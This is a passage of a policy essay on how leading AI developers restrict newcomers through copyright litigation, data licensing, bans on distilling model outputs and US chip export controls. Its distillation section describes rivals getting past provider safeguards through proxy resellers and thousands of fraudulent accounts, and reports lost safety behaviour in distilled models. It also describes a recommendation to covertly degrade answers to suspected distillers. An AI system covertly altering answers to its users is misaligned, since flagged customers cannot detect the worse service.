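Two days after Alsup's ruling, Chhabria also found for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but on much narrower grounds. He thought training would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with books that compete with the ones it learned from. He ruled against the thirteen authors because they had produced no real evidence of this. In the law professor Jorge Contreras's even blunter summary of the ruling, training is "usually not fair use", and Meta won because of poor lawyering on the other side (Contreras 2026). The ruling also left open whether Meta broke the law when it acquired the books. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* explains that the file-sharing software Meta used can upload pieces of a file to strangers while downloading the rest, so Meta may have distributed pirated books as well as taken them.

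The only federal appeals ruling on AI training so far went against a newcomer. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions in plain language. Editors at Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each judgment. A contractor for Ross used thousands of these headnotes to write about 25,000 practice questions, each paired with good and bad answers from court opinions, and Ross trained its system on the questions and answers. Thomson Reuters sued. On September 29, 2026, three Third Circuit judges held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of 2,243 of them was not fair use.

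Ross had closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. Thomson Reuters had used the same headnotes to train its own AI search product, and its predecessor West built the business by republishing judges' opinions, which nobody owns. This looks a lot like kicking away the ladder, although West's editors did write the headnotes and Ross could have paid people to write practice questions from the opinions alone. The ruling has limits, because Ross's system only returned passages from judgments and created no new text, and Ross advertised it as a direct alternative to Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, and that lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reasoning in the chatbot suits almost at once.

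The largest of those suits is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing about a dozen cases together, including *The New York Times v. OpenAI*. The publishers say that OpenAI and Microsoft copied their work to build products that compete with it. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to rule without a trial. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works at stake at 10.8 million. Minimum damages are normally $750 a work, so OpenAI would owe at least $8.1 billion if it lost and every work counted separately.

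*Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports an unsealed message in which Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, called AI products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. This could count heavily against OpenAI if Stein reasons as the judges did in Ross's case. The Justice Department, however, told Stein that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The US Copyright Office had been more cautious, concluding in 2025 that some commercial training goes beyond fair use, especially where the developer got the works illegally.

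Stein also accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Engine Advocacy, which lobbies for start-ups, sided with OpenAI, which is some evidence that newcomers see free training data as their ladder too. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, accepts training as fair use, but not a chatbot fetching a page to answer a question and ignoring the page's licence, according to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026). That distinction may still matter after the case ends.

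Anthropic is also still in court, where music publishers led by Concord are suing it over song lyrics. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarises the company's defence: it trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted items, this was fair use, and users are responsible for any lyrics that Claude reproduces. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that the judge called its fair-use arguments "slippery" at a hearing on October 30. Five days later, a federal judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them file again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

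### European courts

The European Union legislated first, with a 2019 directive that lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has opted out. Research organisations may do so regardless of opt-outs. The main issue in the rulings so far has been what a developer may keep. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) summarises three of them.

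- In Hamburg, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles lists of captioned images for training. An appeals court found that LAION's copying fell within the exception.
- In Munich, the German music-rights society GEMA showed that ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics almost word for word. A regional court held in November 2025 that the model therefore contained copies of the songs.
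- In London the same month, the High Court held that Stability AI's image generator held no copies of Getty Images' photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself, because it could not show that Stability had done it in Britain.

The London and Munich rulings are first-instance judgments, and they disagree partly because Getty, in London, had no evidence like the recited lyrics in the Munich case. The London case also shows that a developer can avoid a country's strict rules by training elsewhere. The EU's AI Act tries to close that gap by requiring companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. European newcomers therefore face opt-outs that few rights holders had registered when GPT-3 was being trained.

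### What a newcomer can still get

A website can use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers may copy its pages. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, checked these files and the terms of service of 14,000 sites whose pages appear in common training sets. In *Consent in Crisis* it reported that sites had used robots.txt to block crawlers from about 5% of the text in C4, a large collection that Google made from a 2019 copy of Common Crawl. Among the best-maintained and most heavily used sources, the share was 28%. Most of the blocking had happened within a year. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4.

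Many sites block crawlers by name, so OpenAI's crawler was blocked most often and those of less famous companies less often. Newcomers may since have lost that advantage. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and let sites charge crawlers per page. A crawler can ignore a site's robots.txt file, which only asks it to stay away, but a network that refuses to deliver the page is harder to get past.

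Newcomers can still get old copies of the web from Common Crawl, which continues to publish its archive. In 2024 the company Hugging Face released FineWeb, a cleaned version of that archive with 15 trillion tokens, about thirty times as many as OpenAI collected for GPT-3. FineWeb includes many pages from sites that now block crawlers. Newcomers lack recent material from those sites, a gap that matters more for a chatbot that answers questions about the news than for one that writes computer code.

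The rest is for sale. The following prices come from press reports, because the parties seldom publish them.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 a book for three years, half to the author |

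A flat fee is much easier for a large company to pay. Reddit's $60 million fee is less than a tenth of 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its August 2026 rate, but it could be all the money a start-up has. Most of the reported deals are not exclusive, and Reddit sold to OpenAI as well as Google. But in 2024 Reddit began blocking search engines that had no agreement with it, which left Google as the only big one showing its newest posts. In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, accusing the company of continuing to copy posts without a licence after saying it had stopped.

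In 2024 an American judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in September 2025 he ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. They would get information about the web addresses in Google's index, such as when Google last crawled a page, and some records of what users searched for and clicked on, but not the text of the pages. The data would help a chatbot find good pages to quote but would add little to a newcomer's training set.

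OpenAI, which asked Google for access to its search results and was turned down, could gain as much as any start-up. Both sides have appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that they hoped to argue the case as early as December 9, 2026. Google has complained that the government's plans for carrying out the order go beyond what Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

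### Crawling in 2020 and paying in 2026

The prices allow a rough comparison. Suppose a start-up in 2026 wants the same kinds of data that OpenAI used for GPT-3 and needs a licence for everything except the open web. At an estimated 120,000 tokens a book, the 67 billion tokens of books in GPT-3's training data come to about 560,000 books. The start-up pays HarperCollins's price for the books, Google's price for Reddit, and the prices News Corp and *The New York Times* got, each for three years. A second version assumes that Alsup is right and the start-up can lawfully buy and scan one copy of each book, at a guessed price of $20 each.

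| | OpenAI in 2020 | 2026, licensed books | 2026, scanned books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Free | Free | Free |
| Books | Paid no licence fees | $2.8 billion | $11 million |
| Reddit | Paid no licence fees | $180 million | $180 million |
| Two news publishers | Paid no licence fees | $220 million | $220 million |
| Total (estimate) | 0 | about $3.2 billion | about $410 million |

The cloud company Lambda estimated that the computing to train GPT-3 would have cost about $4.6 million at commercial prices. Licences at the 2026 prices would have cost $3.2 billion, some 700 times as much. OpenAI, which had raised $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, could not have paid for them. Anthropic could now cover that sum with about 18 days of revenue, but Thinking Machines, which raised about $2 billion in its first funding round, could not.

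These totals are probably too high. A buyer of half a million books would get a discount, and news licences often include the right to show articles in a chatbot's answers, which GPT-3 did not do. A start-up could also skip Reddit and the newspapers and use FineWeb. In 2025 a group led by the research non-profit EleutherAI trained two small models on only public-domain and openly licensed text, and the models performed about as well as Meta's models of the same size from 2023. A company that only wants a decent model does not need any of the licences.

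The law matters far more than the price list, because the difference of about $2.8 billion between the two versions for 2026 depends entirely on whether a developer needs the author's permission to train on a book it has bought. If Stein and the appeals courts agree with Alsup, newcomers can have roughly what OpenAI had for the price of second-hand books and a scanner. If they side with the publishers, the leaders will owe large sums for past training but have the revenue to pay, while newcomers will not have the revenue to pay such sums.

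### Who closed the web

Publishers and authors put up most of these barriers to protect themselves. They block crawlers, sue and charge because a chatbot that answers from their articles may keep readers away, and they would have the same reason if every leading developer had been Chinese. The leaders did provoke much of the blocking by copying so much without asking, and it is unfair that later entrants face restrictions because of what earlier ones did. But no leader asked for the web to close, and in court the leaders are asking for the right to keep training for free. In 2025 OpenAI asked Washington to protect that right. Any developer could use it, so on copyright the leaders are mostly trying to keep the ladder in place.

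Their licensing deals may still work against newcomers. The fourth question in a fair-use case is about harm to the copyright owner's market, and judges disagree on whether that includes a market for AI training licences. Sag (2025) notes in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that the trial judge counted damage to the market for AI training data against Ross, whereas Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training licences. If the Ross judge's view prevails, every licence that OpenAI or Google buys becomes evidence that such a market exists, and makes it harder for a company that cannot afford one to claim fair use.

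Google has had a more direct advantage, because sites that wanted to appear in its search results had to allow its main crawler, which also supplied the AI summaries at the top of those results. Google could therefore base its AI answers on pages from sites that had blocked OpenAI.

The leaders that own platforms come closest to what Chang describes. X changed its terms in 2025 to forbid developers to train AI models on its posts, a few months after xAI bought it. YouTube's terms bar outsiders from scraping videos that Google can use itself. Meta trained on pirated books and has sued companies that scrape Facebook and Instagram. All three companies trained AI on material they did not own and now forbid others to do the same with the pages they host. American courts have so far limited how far the companies can enforce these restrictions. In 2024 Meta lost a case against Bright Data, a firm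 that sells scraped data, because Meta's terms did not cover people who collect public posts without logging in. Judge Alsup dismissed a similar suit by X that year, reasoning that a platform should not gain control over posts that belong to its users.

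## Limits on learning from rivals' models

X, YouTube and Meta restrict copying of the pages they host. OpenAI and Anthropic go further and prohibit anyone, including paying customers, from using the text their models write to train a competing model. The rule targets distillation, which Chinese developers have used heavily and American developers routinely use on their own models.

### How distillation works

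The classic method, distillation, comes from Google. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes how to transfer what a large, slow network has learned to a small one that is cheap to run. The large network is now usually called the teacher and the small one the student.

A network that labels photographs gives every possible label a probability. In ordinary training, the network learns only the correct label for each photo, such as "BMW". A student network can learn more from the probabilities produced by a trained network, called the teacher. For a photo of a BMW, the teacher may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, from which the student can learn that cars look more like trucks than like vegetables.

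Such small numbers barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues flatten the probabilities by dividing every score by a number T, called the temperature:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score for label i and qᵢ is its probability. Suppose the teacher's scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%, which gives the student more to learn from.

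Training then adjusts the student to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = (1 − a) · T² · H(p, q) + a · H(y, q′)

H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the student's softened probabilities q match the teacher's, p. The second term compares the correct label y with the student's ordinary probabilities q′, at T = 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small weight a on the correct label. The T² offsets the effect of a higher temperature, which weakens the teacher's influence on the student by a factor of about 25 at T = 5.

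On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained the ordinary way, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

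A language model works the same way, with tokens in place of labels. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, and picks one. A developer who has the teacher's weights can compare the teacher's full list of probabilities with the student's. A paying customer normally gets only the text the model produces and, at most, the probabilities of a few other likely tokens.

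The student therefore trains on the teacher's answers as if a person had written them. It learns less from each answer than it would from the teacher's full list of probabilities, but a distiller can make up for that by collecting more answers. If the teacher continues a sentence with "lorry" in 21 answers out of 100, a student trained on all 100 will learn to give "lorry" a chance of about 21%.

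### Five thousand answers from o1

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). One of its examples is *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a project led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers in which OpenAI's o1 models reconsidered or corrected themselves, and had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, translate them into Chinese. They used the resulting 10,750 question-and-answer pairs in the two languages to further train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B.

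The questions were all mathematical, but the model also improved in other areas. Its score on one set of general questions rose from 77.2 to 87.2. It got worse at some things, and its accuracy on one set of factual questions fell from 69% to 63%.

In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model on tens of thousands of answers from o1-mini. The trained model solved 13 of 30 problems from a hard American school competition, against 12 for o1-preview, a difference that means little. o1-mini solved 21, and *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the student was still behind its teacher. Huang and colleagues thought the method itself kept a student from surpassing its teacher, and warned that researchers who relied on it would stop inventing anything. They also complained that other teams were training models on o1's answers without admitting it.

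A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that learning from rivals' models appeals to companies short of chips because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. A Chinese team can ask an American model a hard question once and use the answer in training as often as it likes.

### Contracts, closed accounts and hidden reasoning

Distillation is legal, so the first barrier is contractual. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to use output to develop models that compete with its products, with some exceptions, and its *Europe Terms of Use* also forbid individual users to extract output automatically. Anthropic bars customers from training competing systems without its permission. These clauses apply to a five-person start-up in Ohio or Nairobi as much as to Alibaba. OpenAI otherwise gives customers ownership of the output, so a company may print it, sell it or use it to teach its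 staff.

Some other developers allow their models' output to be used to train new models. Meta's licence for Llama 2 in 2023 banned the use of its output to improve other language models, but from 2024 Meta allowed this if the new model's name began with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone distil it.

Developers also keep rivals out by closing their accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. Chinese developers have reached it through proxy services that resell access. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By July, Anthropic was closing accounts "on the order of millions" a week,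 its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, told a conference (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

Anthropic has also changed the product. It runs classifiers that look for the patterns of a distillation campaign, and it can require users it suspects to prove their identity. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, as o1 did from the start, because the full reasoning is the most useful part for training a student model. This also means honest customers see less of how the model reached its answer. Since the Fable 5.1 model, new accounts that connect by API can no longer edit the earlier parts of a conversation on which Claude's reasoning depends.

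Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives much larger numbers than the February announcement:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
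| Total | | about 190 million |

Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of the total. Some of these exchanges had purposes other than teaching a student model. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and returned its answers as their own, and that Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Only Anthropic has the logs, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

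### The government joins in

The companies asked Washington for help early. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Later that month, Anthropic called for coordinated action by industry and policymakers. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials complained to Chinese regulators, who defended distillation as a standard technique and made no firm commitments. On July 21, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft".

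In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation of American models. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to its scale here and to the use of false identities. They describe distillation as the "core" of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement.

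The advisory does not legally bind the six firms. It recommends that American companies detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers is troubling because a customer whom the software flags by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### What the barriers have cost Chinese developers

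The best evidence that distillation helped Chinese developers is a delay at Z.AI after distillation became harder. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 and missed the date. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed safeguards against distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. The same person thought that new American limits on renting chips abroad could delay the model until 2027.

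Moonshot has slowed down too, for the same reason, and has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Barriers at two companies are therefore less effective if a third company's model is nearly as good and easier to copy.

This evidence comes from anonymous sources, and a company whose giant model is late would perhaps rather blame Americans than its own training run. Z.AI also released a smaller model, the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4, on November 23, and says it matches models three or four times its size. If that is right, the delay hasn't set the company back much.

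### How much of China's progress it explains

In July, Chhabra estimated the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" if Chinese firms had not distilled. By that estimate, distillation gained China between three months and a year. Even on Anthropic's account, Chinese developers would be within 18 months of the best American models without distillation, which suggests that much of their progress has other causes.

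An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot denies relying on distillation.

Parts of the agencies' advisory don't fit together, so it doesn't settle the matter. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But two of these, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates would still be wrong. They also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.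 That is possible, but Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and K3 appeared on July 16, so Fable's answers can only have shaped the last stage of K3's development.

The advisory is more convincing when it calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading, since the figure leaves out the cost of data. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run. But answers from a rival's model are cheap. If each of Anthropic's 190 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the answers would cost about $11 million at $30 per million output tokens, the price OpenAI charged for Sol. A distiller avoids the far larger cost of developing the teacher model.

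The same guess gives 380 billion tokens, about 2.5% of the text in FineWeb, the free collection of web pages. A developer still needs chips to train a base model on trillions of other tokens before the teacher's answers are of much use. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips.

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) accepts that distillation gives Chinese developers a start on reasoning, but attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Fedasiuk expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without ending it, which seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. If distillation were the main cause of that progress, other followers should have caught up as well. Claude is much easier to buy in France than in China, yet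 the French developer Mistral has not caught up. The comparison is only suggestive, because Mistral may be obeying contracts that forbid distillation.

Everyone who offers an estimate has a stake in it. Anthropic sells the models being copied, and in February it used its accusation of copying to defend export controls, arguing that China's rapid advances did not prove that the controls had failed. American officials have the same reason to attribute those advances to copying. Chinese engineers want credit for their own work, and their employers want to avoid sanctions. Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to almost everyone, told American companies that they should "absolutely" use Chinese models when those are cheaper than American ones.

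### The charge of inconsistency

When Anthropic made its accusation in February, many people found it funny. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a Reddit user's "How the turn tables" and mentions Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books. In July, the TechRadar column *It’s hard to feel sorry for AI companies* (Collins, 2026) described China as giving the companies a taste of their own medicine. The complaint also applies to OpenAI, and to Google and Meta to the extent that they restrict what others may learn from their models. These companies trained on other people's work without permission, defend that as fair use, and object when others train on theirs.

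The companies have several replies, of very different quality.

Distillers break a contract they accepted, whereas OpenAI had no contract with most of the authors whose pages it copied. But OpenAI reportedly transcribed YouTube videos against YouTube's terms, and Reddit accuses Anthropic of a similar breach. Showing that Moonshot broke a rule also doesn't answer Chang's complaint, which is about the rule itself, and here the leading developers wrote it.

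The false accounts are a much better reason for anger. Anthropic describes accounts opened with stolen credit cards and access keys taken from legitimate businesses, and customers of DeepSeek and Moonshot whose private data went to an American company without their knowledge. These people were robbed or deceived, whatever one thinks of distillation. A Chinese developer could not have bought access honestly, because Anthropic does not sell to it, but that hardly excuses the stolen cards.

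Fedasiuk therefore wants Washington to punish the fraud but leave distillation itself legal. He adds that a general ban could not be enforced, because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that making models impossible to distil would protect two or three laboratories and harm everyone else.

Judge Alsup drew a similar line in Anthropic's own case, allowing the training but condemning the pirated library. Anyone who thinks that ruling was fair to Anthropic should probably accept that a start-up may train on Claude's answers if it buys them honestly, although Anthropic's terms forbid such training.

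The scale of rivals' copying is a weak argument from companies that copied most of the public web. At 2,000 tokens each, the 190 million exchanges contain less text than OpenAI took from Common Crawl to train GPT-3 in 2020.

Anthropic warns that a distilled model acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. It says its own research found that distilled models gained ability in dangerous areas such as biology even when the exchanges they trained on contained little about them, but its report gives no figures for this. Huang and colleagues measured a related effect by putting 600 questions from three safety tests to their Qwen model before and after it trained on o1's answers. The share of safe responses fell from 94.3% to 93.0% overall, and from 92% to 86.5% on one of the tests. The training data was mathematics and nobody was trying to remove a safeguard, so a careless distiller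 could probably do more damage.

But the same danger exists with any strong open-weight model, distilled or not, and the contracts also bind newcomers with excellent safeguards. If safety were the only reason for the clause, Anthropic could give permission to any developer that passed a safety test.

The last reply is that web pages were published for anyone to read, whereas a model's answers are a paid service, produced at a cost for one customer. But books are sold too, and the developers who used pirate libraries paid nothing for them. Paying customers would seem to have a better claim to learn from what they bought. The reply is stronger on competition. A distiller picks questions that will draw out the teacher's most valuable skills, then sells a substitute to the teacher's customers, which is close to what counted against Ross Intelligence in its case with Westlaw. Many novelists and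 news publishers make the same complaint about chatbots trained on their work.

The charge of inconsistency against OpenAI and Anthropic therefore mostly stands, and the fraud, though serious, does not refute it. Whether they are also kicking away the ladder depends on how narrowly one defines what they are withholding. On a narrow definition, it is the chance to learn from a stronger chatbot. OpenAI never had that help, because no stronger chatbot existed when it trained GPT-3, and newcomers can still train on old copies of the web much as it did. Chang's examples suggest a broader definition. The Swiss and the Dutch got ahead by copying inventions of every kind, and he objects to rich countries denying copying in general to those who come later.

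Patents, the rule Chang has most in mind, last about 20 years, and inventors have to publish their inventions to get them. OpenAI's ban on using its output to build competing models has no end date, while the company now publishes little about how its models work.

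## Limits on rivals' access to chips

A start-up can train a model on old copies of the web without using Claude's answers, but it can't train one without chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers want, and TSMC makes them. Both companies rely on American technology, so US law lets the government decide who may buy the chips almost anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has changed the rules every year since 2022.

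### Limits and workarounds

The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence to send China any chip that both calculated above a set speed and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that pass results to one another, and chips with slow connections sit idle while they wait for data. Nvidia slowed the connections on its two best chips, the A100 and the H100, and legally sold the new versions to China as the A800 and the H800. DeepSeek trained V3, the model it built R1 on, with 2,048 H800s.

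In October 2023 BIS stopped counting connection speed, which ended legal sales of both chips. Since then it has relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of calculations a chip does each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The new limit was 4,800, and lower for chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400.

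TPP leaves out memory speed. A chatbot reads its weights from memory for every token it writes, so when it is answering customers, memory speed often limits it more than processing power does. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, rated Nvidia's H20 chip 20% faster than the banned H100 at this work and urged BIS to block its export. The Trump administration did so in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and in August asked Nvidia for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's processing power and faster memory, in return for 25% of the revenue.

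Under a January 2026 rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would consider licences case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, but would still normally refuse them for shipments from third countries and for Chinese companies' sites abroad (Federal Register, 2026). The rule also gave American buyers priority. Exporters had to show that the sales would not take factory capacity away from American customers, and they could send China no more than half the volume they sold at home.

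### Quotas for most of the world

In its last days, the Biden administration had tried much broader limits. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), or the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips more or less freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. About 120 countries were in the middle group, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland. Each had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 top chips, which it could double by giving Washington certain assurances, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

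Chips for cloud companies with global approval did not count against the quota, according to BIS guidance. Only companies from the United States or one of the 18 allies could get this approval. Under the conditions BIS set, each could put at most 25% of its computing power outside those countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside that group. A cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have installed 70,000 in India, more than India's basic quota for everyone else. An Indian company could apply for its own allowance, but only to build in a named country.

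*2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, includes the words "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" in its full title. Microsoft did not want the rule, and in February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, publicly asked Trump to drop the quotas, but the rule could still have favoured the company. The report also points out that the rule classed companies by their ultimate parent, so Volvo would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it.

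The Diffusion Rule, if enforced, would probably have fit Chang's charge more closely than any other American chip policy, because it capped what dozens of friendly countries could build. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still rent one abroad. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre operator in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing.

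American officials suspect that some chips went further than that. Their main suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

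BIS issued the new rule the following week, and it took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that operate together count as one. The requirement also applies if the owner of the chips takes on Chinese customers later. Centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

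Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP of 15,800 gives about 760 chips. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, gives nearly the same figure, 750, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. That is very small by the standards of the leading developers:

| | H100s or equivalent |
|---|---|
| Limit for a data centre's Chinese customers, November 2026 | 760 |
| DeepSeek's V3, final training run, 2024 | 2,048 |
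| Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, 2024 | about 16,000 |
| Basic country quota under the Diffusion Rule | 50,000 |
| xAI's first Memphis cluster, 2024 | 100,000 |
| Amazon's cluster for Anthropic, October 2025 | about 330,000 |

The last figure is the H100 equivalent of the nearly 500,000 chips of its own design that Amazon said it had installed, each with about two-thirds of an H100's TPP. The limit is a quarter of 1% of that. Running and cooling 760 H100s takes a little over one megawatt, while the campus that OpenAI has leased in Ohio is meant to draw 10,000 megawatts.

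With 760 chips, a Chinese company could stay under the limit and still train a model that is good by the standards of late 2024, but not one that competes with the best of 2026. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which is about two months on 2,048 chips or five months on 760. The company could also rent 700 chips in each of twenty separate data centres to answer customers' questions, because each question can go to a different site. If it linked the sites to train one model, their chips would count together. This fits the aim in the rule's text, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), of undermining these companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips.

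The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file reports. Factories that make advanced chips for designers in the restricted countries now have fewer ways to show that a chip is not for AI data centres. This affects Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad.

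### What the companies asked for

In March 2025 the leading developers sent the White House their suggestions for its AI plan, and they disagreed about chips. Anthropic asked the government to restrict the H20 and to lower the number of chips a buyer in the Diffusion Rule's middle group could get without a licence, then about 1,700 H100s a year. In April it urged the administration to keep and strengthen the rule.

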